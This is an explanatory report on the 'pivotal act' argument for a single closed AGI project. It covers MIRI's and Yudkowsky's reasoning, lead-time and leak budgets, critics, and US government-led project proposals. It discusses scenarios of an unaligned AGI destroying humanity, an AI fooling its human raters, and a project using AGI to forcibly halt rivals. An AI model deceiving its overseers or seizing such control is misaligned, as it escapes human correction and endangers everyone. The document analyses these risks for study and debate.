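# The pivotal act in the argument for a single closed AGI project

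## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. Some writers on AI risk have argued that one secretive, well-guarded project should build AGI because it could be extremely dangerous. Their argument depends on what they call a pivotal act, a single large action in which the builders of the first safe AGI use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

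Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the best-known version of the argument between 2015 and 2017. MIRI (2017) outlined the reasoning in that year's fundraising appeal. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), published from a 2017 draft, sets out standards for the project itself. Some readers mistook the outline for MIRI's own plan, but *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well. A separate argument, based on rivalry between states, supports a similar project run by a government.

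People use the word AGI loosely. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed grading systems by performance, generality and autonomy. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The argument for a closed project depends less on the label than on whether a system meets Yudkowsky's threshold. Such a system would have enough cognitive capacity to settle humanity's long-run future, for good or ill, and a model could pass every exam without being able to do that.

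An AGI is aligned if it reliably does what its operators intend without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky sets a lower bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out one huge engineering task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty.

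Engineers normally learn from failures. Yudkowsky claims that this stops working once a system is capable enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, whose failures they survive. But they must then apply those lessons to a stronger system that they have never run, and a bad enough mistake there would leave nobody to correct it. He calls this the "first critical try". His examples of the dangerous level include a system that could design molecular machinery and pay a stranger over the internet to mix the ingredients, and one that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and expects that people would work out which ideas were sound if they had a century and unlimited retries.

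Many researchers reject the view that there will be only one try. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* lists Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth among the view's supporters, and Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI labs as opponents.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a wiki for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term came into wider use only when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. That definition, in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

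The term is "guarded", meaning that its users agree in advance not to stretch it. *Guarded definition* gives the example of a researcher who reasons that people are part of nature, that shoppers choosing groceries are therefore an instance of natural selection, and that a programme in evolutionary biology ought to fund her study of supermarkets. Yudkowsky expected the same temptation in AI safety. Someone with a paper on self-driving vehicles and unemployment might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an arms race in AI. Each step may be true, but the paper is still only one of many small influences on relations between countries, and it leaves the danger from AGI unchanged.

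Arbital uses a card game to illustrate how large a change must be to count as pivotal. Someone deals through a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, until an ace turns up. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Dealing one per cent more slowly would not be pivotal either.

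"Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as good events, so an AI taking over the universe was a pivotal event. This made it awkward to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, because the answer depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts. By late 2021 researchers were using the term only for good events, and the Arbital page now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones.

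One pivotal act is using a limited AGI to prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising. "Limited" here means task-directed. The system carries out human orders that it can complete with a bounded amount of effort, and does not pursue large goals of its own into the indefinite future. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe. The system can check with its operators during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task demands. Specifying one task safely is hard, but may also be simpler than specifying everything people value. The hope is only to make the problem "insanely difficult" rather than "impossibly difficult".

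The prevention may be temporary, but a delay of a few years does not count by itself. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to stretching the term to cover such delays. One commenter there replies that a delay can be pivotal if it lasts as long as people need, or if they have a second plan that turns the extra years into a lasting solution.

A pivotal act has to change who can do what afterwards. Curing cancer would be a very good thing, but it does not count, because any group able to build a dangerous AGI could still build one the next day. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is on the same list of events that fall short, and it has since happened. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had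 found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day. Some people wondered whether the result marked the beginning of superintelligence, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The proof may well be evidence of how capable AI systems have become, but it was not a pivotal act, because it did not stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI.

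The general definition is broader than the argument for a closed project needs, since it also covers acts such as raising human intelligence far beyond today's best minds. *AGI Ruin* uses the term specifically for an act that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world", and this report uses it in that sense from here on. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AGI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take and does not advocate it.

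### The argument in five links

The argument consists of three premises and two inferences.

1. *The offence link.* One unaligned AGI, anywhere, could destroy humanity even if aligned AGIs already exist.
2. *The window link.* Others will be able to build such a system within months to a few years of the first.
3. *The first-system link.* Only the first aligned AGI, used by its builders, can stop all the others in time.
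4. *The organisation link.* The builders therefore need a preserved lead, no leaks and trustworthy command.
5. *The single-project link.* There should therefore be one closed project and not several.

The offence link amounts to the claim that aligned AGIs could not shield everyone from an unaligned one. If they could, the world could live with late and careless builders.

Yudkowsky gives various figures for the window link. In *AGI Ruin*, five more actors are able to destroy the world two years after the leader is. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, somebody else builds the fatal system "3 months or 2 years later". He reasons that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so AGI comes within reach of increasingly weak actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. He argues that if the most powerful actors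 all held back, they would postpone the deadline but not remove it.

It matters that the premises concern *all* the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each new group able to build AGI has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the world with it, independently of the rest. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, after five groups, and about 12 per cent after twenty. Stopping most groups, or making each one more careful, slows the decline, but the chance of survival still heads towards zero as long as new groups keep arriving and each carries the same risk.

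Anyone who accepts the offence link and the window link, and also assumes that at least one of the later builders will go ahead and get it wrong, must conclude that someone has to stop all the others. This could be a government that controls the supply of chips, a group of states with a treaty and inspectors, or the AI companies acting together, and they could start before any AGI exists. The premises so far don't imply that a laboratory has to do it, or that it requires an AGI.

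The first-system link specifies who would act and what they would use. In *Minimality principle*, a wiki entry from October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that the first AGI ever built should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the next ones from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the kind of thinking the plan requires of the AGI, so a plan can meet this standard and still look alarming to outsiders. He turns to an AGI because he thinks people are too weak to stop the other builders, who are on roughly the same level as them and do not want to be stopped. In the *Discussion*, he said that even a handful of major governments could not do it unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. Andrew Critch, a critic of the position, summarises it in *Pivotal act intentions* as the view that the only or best way to reduce the risk is for an aligned AGI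 team to "forcibly (even if nonviolently) shut down all other AGI projects".

The organisation link covers what this task requires of the people who take it on. One requirement is a lead, the time between the first project reaching a capability and the next project reaching it. The lead must be long enough to make the system safe and then use it. If the next project is twelve months behind and alignment takes ten months, the builders have two months for the pivotal act. If alignment takes fourteen months, they must either run a system they do not trust or let a rival catch up. MIRI expected that developers could not align most kinds of AGI after the fact without "long, multi-year delays", so it wanted them to start with designs that are easy to align.

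A project can also lose its lead through leaks. Closure is a project's ability to keep its ideas, code and models to itself. How much of the lead is lost depends on what leaks. A rival who learns an idea still has to write the code and pay for the training, and saves roughly the time it would have taken to find the idea. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. If a rival copies the weights of an AGI, the rival has the AGI too, and the project loses its lead that day.

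Command is legal and practical control of the AGI. It is trustworthy if the people who hold it understand the danger and would use the power for the common good. The pivotal act makes trustworthy command necessary, because a system that can stop every other AGI project on Earth could presumably also be used against people who object. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a true superintelligence would in principle probably give its holder a decisive advantage. Command matters more when the AGI is designed to carry out tasks. According to Arbital, the users of an AGI that follows orders face the temptation to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas with an AGI that pursues its own goals, the temptation exists mainly while people are still building it.

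MIRI calls a project "operationally adequate" if it meets all of MIRI's standards, which also cover security, resources and the priority of alignment work.

### Closed, well governed, and alone

The phrase "a single closed project" conflates separate claims about secrecy, governance and the number of projects. A company could keep its weights perfectly secure while one reckless owner controls the system. An international laboratory could have excellent oversight and still publish everything it finds. Five companies could each be closed and well governed, and the world's only AGI project could have its weights stolen.

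The claims also need different support. Secrecy matters because of the window link, since leaks help other builders finish sooner. Good governance matters because of what the AGI could do in the wrong hands, and it would matter at least as much if the project had no rivals. The claim that there should be only one project needs the further reason that several projects would reduce one another's leads, however well their leaders run them. Two careful projects that are level have no lead to use for safety work, and either could cause the catastrophe that the other wants to prevent.

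MIRI did not state this step in its 2017 outline. It asked for a technological edge held by "an operationally adequate project", and allowed that AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a large multinational collaboration. An edge requires one project to be ahead, but it doesn't require that project to be the only one. A closed, well-run front-runner with five competitors two years behind could satisfy the organisation link. Under the single-project link, somebody would have to shut those five down, merge them into the leader or keep them from starting.

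## The case for a closed project that carries out a pivotal act

### Working backwards from a good future

The argument for a closed project began as an attempt to explain how things might go well. In its 2017 outline, MIRI worked backward from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most probably lead there, until it reached something people could work on at the time.

Nobody can say with much confidence what the best long-run future looks like, and MIRI expected that anyone who rushed to lock one in would get it catastrophically wrong. MIRI therefore wanted a stable period first, in which people could improve their judgement and learn how to align fully autonomous AGI. That period can't begin while several groups can each destroy the world, so somebody has to end that danger first. MIRI thought this would take a new technology, and that the most likely way to get one in time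 was to have a task-directed AGI develop it.

MIRI called its proposed system a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities it needs to end the danger. A few readers misread this as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as possible. According to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, developers should over-engineer the system for safety and minimize its capabilities, because each additional capability is one more thing to align. The design should still fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended. A commenter on that post sees promise only in a system that never looks for solutions to problems its builders don't want solved, not in one that looks and fails only because it has too little hardware. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AGI that normally searches for plans within a single field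 and needs permission each time it searches across all fields.

According to MIRI's outline, the builders would need a technological edge, held by an operationally adequate project. They would also need to understand their system's internals well enough to say which problem each part was working on and why the parts were safe together. Security engineers can sometimes explain a program this way, but nobody can do so for today's large models. One participant in the online debate *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* says we don't know what preferences current models have and have no reliable way to choose them. So the outline's technical condition looks further from being met than its organisational ones, and even a perfectly run project would still lack this understanding.

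MIRI assumed that things had gone well and looked for the most plausible explanation, which is different from forecasting that a closed project will succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent, and that 6 of those 10 percentage points come from a closed project using an aligned AGI. Such a project is then the best single explanation of success, even though the chance of success by that route is only 6 per cent and the other routes together add 4. MIRI allowed in a footnote that less likely routes deserved some of the world's effort. The outline therefore supports the claim that a pivotal act by the first builders is the *most likely* way to reach a good outcome, which is weaker than the claim in the first-system link that it is the *only* way.

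### Why a weaker system would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued for the stronger claim in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, by ruling out the easier options.

The most obvious alternative is not to build AGI. Yudkowsky argues that a joint promise to hold back would remove the deadline only if progress in computer hardware and software also stopped completely worldwide. A defender of this point in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* expects that someone in a small country with enough GPUs would eventually build AGI, but also thinks a treaty would help greatly. MIRI itself now campaigns for a treaty.

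Another option is to build only systems too weak to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky objects that such a system, like a sponge, would be safe but would do nothing to stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

The remaining option is a "pivotal weak act", in which a system too weak to be dangerous stops every other project. Yudkowsky says nobody has found one because none exists. He thinks people can't stop the other builders themselves, so they need a system that can do things they couldn't work out how to do. In his view, its builders have to run it at a level where it could kill everybody, and rely on its design rather than its weakness to prevent this. He compares it to a nuclear core that will melt down unless its operators actively keep it stable.

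It seems right that the system must be better than people at something, but it need not be dangerous in general, since a machine can be superhuman in one field and useless in the rest. In a published 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule it out. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, he thought a shallow theorem prover would be a plausible way to save the world. But there is no known theorem whose proof would stop a rival from building AGI.

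Yudkowsky thinks that the tasks that would stop a rival require abilities that carry over to other tasks, just as an AI that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its developers wanted that. Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than having it design molecular machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. One participant in the 2026 debate understands Anthropic's plan to be roughly what Ngo suggested, with a sufficiently aligned model inventing the alignment methods for its successors.

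The case against weak pivotal acts therefore rests partly on an argument about how abilities generalise and partly on the fact that people have looked for such an act and not found one. Their failure is some evidence, but they were a small group who had already decided that ordinary politics would not work.

### Is a limited task really easier?

The plan also assumes that developers can align an AGI for one limited task sooner than they can align it with everything people value. Yudkowsky's usual example of a limited task is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without doing any damage. The ambitious alternative is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that a fully autonomous AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

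Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned this ordering in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*. She argued that what a given agent wants is a natural concept, probably with a fairly short mathematical description, but that "without undesirable side effects" is not. Deciding which side effects are undesirable takes a great deal of knowledge about human values, so the limited task could turn out to be the harder one.

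Yudkowsky replied that developers would have to infer what people want in situations nobody has faced, from data gathered while the AI was still weak, and that an AI can fool the people rating it. He thought this was much harder than training an AI to accept correction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded to Kosoy that a limited task is not easier in every respect, but he could not see anyone getting CEV to work within a few months or years of the first AGI. He also thought that a CEV system that was 95 per cent right would carry a much larger risk of astronomical suffering than a limited system that was 95 per cent right.

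Bensinger hoped that building an AGI that thought only about one small volume of space would remove the need to define side effects. John Wentworth pointed out that a system that built molecular machines inside a one-metre cube and ignored everything outside it might release as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening in a very intelligent system. He had in mind a system that was only slightly superhuman, perhaps located in Antarctica or on the Moon, with people watching for waste products.

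Wentworth's example shows that Kosoy had a point, since even a tightly confined task needs some account of what people care about. Bensinger's argument about time still stands as long as the step about the window holds. Kosoy hoped to avoid the time limit by working out most of the theory of alignment, possibly including a mathematical understanding of deep learning, before anyone knew how to build AGI. There would then be no need to choose the limited task first, but only if the theory were ready in time.

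### What the project would need

*Six Dimensions* began as a reply to an AI researcher. Yudkowsky had complained that there was no project a person could join to work on AGI for the common good, and the researcher asked what a good one would look like. Yudkowsky listed six requirements: trustworthy command, closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and sufficient resources. He graded each from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", with a further grade of "excellent" for command, security and resources, but said he mostly cared whether a project was adequate.

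He set his standards for closure and security because he expected the builders to have an AGI for at least a year before they could align it, even for the smallest act that would stop everyone else. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

Under this assumption, a leak to the wider world is fatal. Yudkowsky thought that theft by several intelligence agencies would very probably be fatal too, because the governments would fear one another and at least one would misjudge the danger. In 2021 he described a case in which China, Russia and France all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies. The builders might also destroy the world by rushing to finish before a race could start.

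Leaked ideas do damage more slowly. Yudkowsky guessed that the key ideas and design lessons from a careful project would let someone else build an *unalignable* AGI with a tenth of the labour. That builder could use the project's research and skip the safety work.

An adequate project must be secure enough that a major government couldn't use routine means to steal its code unnoticed. Its staff must pass checks like those for a government security clearance, and its code must be kept under guard on machines with no outside connection. Everyone must accept the secrecy and be told only what they need to know. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an idea known to 150 employees would eventually get out, if only through casual conversation.

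He also wanted secrecy to begin long before AGI was in sight. Researchers gain status by announcing a result, more by explaining it, and still more by releasing the code and model, and he thought each step brought everybody's AGI closer. A company that stopped publishing only in the final months would already have published nearly everything a rival needed, and the rival might then catch up in about three more months.

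Some readers doubted that secrecy could achieve what the plan requires. One pointed out that researchers can resign and take what they know to a competitor or start their own company. Another worried about groupthink, since each additional person who understands a plan might notice a stupid mistake. The worry about groupthink is awkward for Yudkowsky, because he thinks that some of the project's central ideas will be wrong and that somebody has to notice before they fail. But a closed project does not have to hide its existence. In the comments on *Six Dimensions*, Bensinger said that an adequate project should usually advertise itself loudly, so that people would know where to put their effort.

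#### A time budget

A simple sum, with figures chosen for illustration, shows how the lead and the leaks interact. Start the clock when the leading project first has a system that could be dangerous. Let L be its lead in months, S the time it takes to make the system safe, and T the time it takes to carry out the pivotal act. The plan requires

S + T ≤ L.

Now suppose that something leaks in month t, to someone who needs R more months to turn it into a working AGI. That person finishes in month t + R. The builders have until then or until the end of their lead, whichever comes first, so the plan requires

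S + T ≤ min(L, t + R).

The table uses a 24-month lead, which Yudkowsky calls adequate, and 12 months to make the system safe, which is his minimum. The 6 months for the act are a guess. The builders therefore need 18 months in every row.

| Case | Months available | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| No leak | 24 | 6 months to spare |
| Ideas leak in month 3, thief needs 4 months | 7 | 11 months short |
| Ideas leak in month 14, thief needs 4 months | 18 | Just enough |
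| Runnable copy leaks in month 3 | 3 | 15 months short |
| No leak, but the lead is only 12 months | 12 | 6 months short |

A larger lead does not help after an early leak. If the project in the second row had started ten years ahead, it would still have only seven months. Yudkowsky therefore treats closure as a separate requirement, rather than asking only for more money and better researchers.

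Yudkowsky's figures leave little time for the plan. In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, he said that, in the best case, only a few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. If making the system safe takes at least a year and the act takes another six months, that period must last at least 18 months. The plan therefore works only near the top of his range, or for a project that has deliberately built up an unusual lead. Yudkowsky would probably accept this, since he was describing what success would require and expected failure.

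The six-month guess for the act may be too low. A participant in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* suggests that people might need months or years to understand an AGI's design for, say, machines that destroy GPUs, and to check that the machines would attack nothing else. Another year of checking would bring the total to 30 months and use up the whole lead.

However, the calculation assumes that the next project to reach AGI will certainly cause a disaster, which Yudkowsky did not assume. He imagined DeepMind reaching AGI first and Anthropic about a year later, and thought Anthropic might choose not to turn its system up to a lethal level. The time available therefore lasts until the first careless project reaches AGI, and a careful runner-up doesn't shorten it unless someone steals its code.

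### Who decides after the act

A successful pivotal act would leave the operators with a great deal of power, and Yudkowsky expects them to keep it. He reasons that the first AGI would be far weaker than a true superintelligence, because its builders would have given up capability to make it easier to understand. It could not defend anyone against a superintelligence, and its operators could barely keep it safe, and only with constant supervision.

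Such a system could not discreetly monitor other AGI projects while leaving them free to do as they liked. The monitoring would have to be so strict that it would be simpler and safer for the original operators to run any further tasks on the original machine. Anyone who wanted superhuman engineering done would have to ask them, so every use of AGI would pass through "a single effective veto point". Yudkowsky thinks the same would be true if other groups were allowed their own AGIs under tight supervision, because a central authority would still need the power to stop them.

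The operators could refuse to let people raise human intelligence, copy minds into computers or build a better AGI to carry out CEV. Yudkowsky's example of a terrible outcome is a universe in which 99.9 per cent of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth decided that simulated people were not real people. He considers this plausibly much worse than extinction, and no better if the decision had been made by a vote.

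He gives the veto point as his reason for requiring a commitment to the common good, which he lists separately from trustworthy command. Adequate command requires every member of the governing board to understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board must also accept that the technical leaders may prepare to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI. Commitment to the common good concerns what the people in control would do with their power. They should care about the welfare of people alive today and about the very long run, and they should be humble enough not to carry out every plan that seems good to them.

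A project could meet either the command requirement or the moral one and fail the other. A board that fully understood the danger might still want to rule the world. The command requirement makes the moral one more important, because it protects the technical leaders from the people who would normally overrule them. Yudkowsky also provides no outside check. He grades command "excellent" when no local authority could step in and undo the safety measures, so he counts outside authority mainly as a threat.

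#### The charge of world takeover

Mitchell Porter, another reader, objected that MIRI had come to aim for an AI "that can take over the world without killing anyone", and had put off the question of how to use that power. He doubted that the arrangement would be stable, because whoever stopped all other AGI projects would become a kind of world government and would be tempted to use the AGI for other purposes. He also argued that destroying GPUs would not work forever, because people can compute in other ways. Porter wanted researchers to work out CEV before AGI arrived and tell everyone, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do.

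Bensinger replied, also in the comments on *Six Dimensions*, that "taking over the world" brings to mind wars over scarce resources, whereas here everyone dies if nobody acts, and the universe has far more than enough for everybody. He added that Porter's plan also seizes control of the future, and does so faster, since an AI that carries out CEV would start reshaping the world at once. He argued that a limited pivotal act would at least let humanity wait, and that the operators could use the time for a long and genuine debate with the rest of the world about what to do next.

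This is a good answer to the charge that only MIRI's plan involves a takeover, but a much weaker answer to concerns about stability. Bensinger accepted that the arrangement carries serious risks and moral hazards whoever runs it, and that the period after the act would be fragile. He said he shared Porter's pessimism about any group that would feel inclined to give in to the temptations. His reply describes the sort of people the plan needs, but not how to find them or keep them in charge. Critch expects the plan to create distrust within the team even before it has an AGI to use.

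#### How much time the act would buy

The act is meant to give people time, but Thomas Cederborg questions whether it would. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, he assumes that nearly all of the plan works. A limited AI removes every outside competitor and gives a group of enhanced humans unlimited time to think, and a majority of the group can vote to launch a fully autonomous AI. The most recently enhanced members then discover that the enhancement has changed their values. The others can take away their votes if they find out, so the newcomers have a reason to push for an immediate launch, with a goal that nobody has examined properly.

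In his other, more ordinary example, a launch requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has the votes today but loses support every year, so it may decide to launch while it still can.

Haste is risky because mistakes in such goals can stay hidden for a long time. Cederborg points to a version of CEV in which delegates representing different people negotiate over what the AI should do. This version gave extra influence to anyone who wanted to hurt others, and nobody noticed for years.

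He has shown that ending the race between projects can leave a race inside the winning project, but not how likely that is. The people in charge could reduce the danger with a rule that forbade any launch for fifty years, if no majority could repeal it. The referendum example is also a problem for Bensinger's long public debate, because letting more people decide makes the outcome fairer but also makes shifting majorities a normal part of the process.

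### What Yudkowsky says about one great project

Yudkowsky warns against reading this as a call for a new Manhattan Project. He rates a project's resources as "adequate" if it has a two-year lead over everyone else. He describes a single dominant project only under "excellent", where good researchers join it voluntarily and its major rivals lack either the money or the talent to match it. In 2021 he hoped that several groups might go closed, and that if more than one had an AGI, they would coordinate and avoid an arms race.

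He calls a single global Manhattan Project "unrealistic". Such a project would have vastly more computing power than anyone else and could spend an extra ten years or more on alignment. He says people should not try to create one, because nobody could give it adequate command, alignment mindset and commitment to the common good, and they would only add a more dangerous competitor to the race. If that competitor did align its AGI, he thinks its probable commanders would create a serious risk of suffering on an enormous scale. His examples of unsuitable commanders are Trump, Putin and the United Nations Security Council.

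He faces the same difficulty with security. The thieves he fears most are state intelligence agencies, and the best protection against them is another state's security services. But he finds it hard to see how a project could seek military-grade protection without making things worse, because any body able to provide it would be very hard to trust with command. His "adequate" standard is a compromise that stops routine, silent theft but leaves the project exposed to a determined effort. States would have the strongest reason to try during the dangerous year, when the system was nearly ready.

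Merging the existing projects would not solve the problem either, because a merger removes a competitor but can lower the standards that made the better project worth protecting. If a tightly closed project joins a looser one, the result is a closed group inside an open organisation, which Yudkowsky grades as inadequate. Similarly, if a project that screens its staff joins one that does not, the merged project includes unscreened staff.

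Yudkowsky considered the alignment mindset the hardest requirement. He argued that people who lack it usually can't tell who has it, so a rich organisation or government that starts a new project will almost certainly choose the wrong people. In 2017 he thought that getting it right essentially meant trusting either himself or Nate Soares, though he did not entirely rule out a project with Paul Christiano in technical command. This makes the argument hard for an outsider to act on, because by his account most outsiders can't judge whether a project meets its most important condition. When MIRI published the document in 2022, Bensinger wrote that no existing AGI project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements.

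## The case for a government-led project based on rivalry between states

Some writers want the US government to run an AGI project much like the one Yudkowsky described, equally secret and equally protective of its lead, although Yudkowsky himself did not want a government to run it. These writers mainly fear that another state, usually China, will build AGI first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. One of them, *IV. The Project*, describes the organisation he expects. He writes mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he thinks will follow soon after AGI.

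### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. He thinks that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He expects the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to notice this and launch a formidable AGI effort of its own.

China would not have to match American research if it could steal the results. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from an intelligence service that had made stealing them its top priority. Protecting them from such a service would require vetting the researchers, monitoring them constantly, moving them into a secure government facility and guarding the data centres. He says security alone is almost enough to justify a government project.

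A protected lead would then give the project time for safety work. If test results looked ambiguous, it might delay its next training run by three months. Competing companies would find this hard because each would have to trust the others to wait too, whereas a merged project could decide on its own. Aschenbrenner favors one project over several for this reason, and because he wants to pool the West's best scientists and every available chip.

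Aschenbrenner also wants a government chain of command. He thinks a chief executive with a private superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and would not need the company's employees to cooperate because AI would have replaced most of them. He would rather rely on the courts, laws and military traditions that have restrained governments for centuries, "regardless of the Administration". Yudkowsky cares more about which people are in charge. One of the safeguards Aschenbrenner lists, that generals refuse illegal orders, would weaken if the government could replace soldiers with AI, because it would no longer depend on their consent.

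The Project need not involve outright nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagines the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The government would deal with this venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, and expects the Project to be under way by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about how soon AGI will arrive rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The timing matters to the argument because Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly.

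### From an essay to a proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States had to get there first. He said the money would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

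Paying five rival companies to go faster would fit Kuiken's description. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, likewise proposed more than one "moonshot" program. People who call for a Manhattan Project often mean its urgency and budget, and may not want the labs to merge or stop publishing.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, worked out what a real project would involve. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that has studied the national security risks of AI since before Aschenbrenner's essays, and they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists. They also visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, and the group identified an attack costing less than $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility. The data centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six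 months.

Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. They withhold most of their sources' names and black out many passages, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports that conclusion. Their argument that a project in a race must prevent both theft and sabotage is easier to assess. Even if a building protects the project's weights perfectly from theft, a rival can destroy it. The project must then stop work or move to a less secure site, where the rival can steal the weights. Harris and Harris think the project would need new data centres, because the teams they know of have found no way to make existing ones secure enough.

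In this argument, the United States should actively delay China's progress, secure its own labs, and push towards a controlled superintelligence only after securing them. Otherwise, faster American research would help China at least as much as it helped the United States.

The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, while the companies did the technical work. Most of the specialists the authors interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run it from day to day. The authors want several people to approve major decisions, and they want the overseers to talk directly to the researchers rather than only to their managers. They are less confident than Aschenbrenner about existing institutions, and write that America's checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". New institutions would have to be in place before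 superintelligence existed, and the authors admit nobody has experience designing them.

### What the US government has done

The Trump administration describes AI development as a race, and it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with the aim of winning. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* found that a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress, but that much of the work on infrastructure, energy and exports was unfinished.

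On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the programme's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It requires the Department of Energy to build a secure platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Scientists would use the platform on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Department of Energy said the work would involve its 17 national laboratories, industry and universities.

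The Genesis Mission order directs officials to set up agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners, subject to vetting and classification rules. It does not merge the AI companies or take control of their models. The order never mentions AGI, and the mission is not a project to build it. It might still make a later AGI project easier, since the department that Harris and Harris would put in charge would already have a secure platform and working relationships with AI developers.

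The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google were all aiming to build AGI or superintelligence. The government's programmes had left that work to competing private companies.

### How much computing power one project could gather

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what would happen if the government brought together private AI chips in one project and spent about as large a share of the economy on it as was spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

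At its peak, the Apollo programme took 0.8 per cent of US GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends at that rate for three years, that 80 per cent of the money goes to hardware, and that computing per dollar rises by 30 per cent each year. A 100-day training run on the chips bought would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. They also projected Nvidia's sales to US companies and got the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

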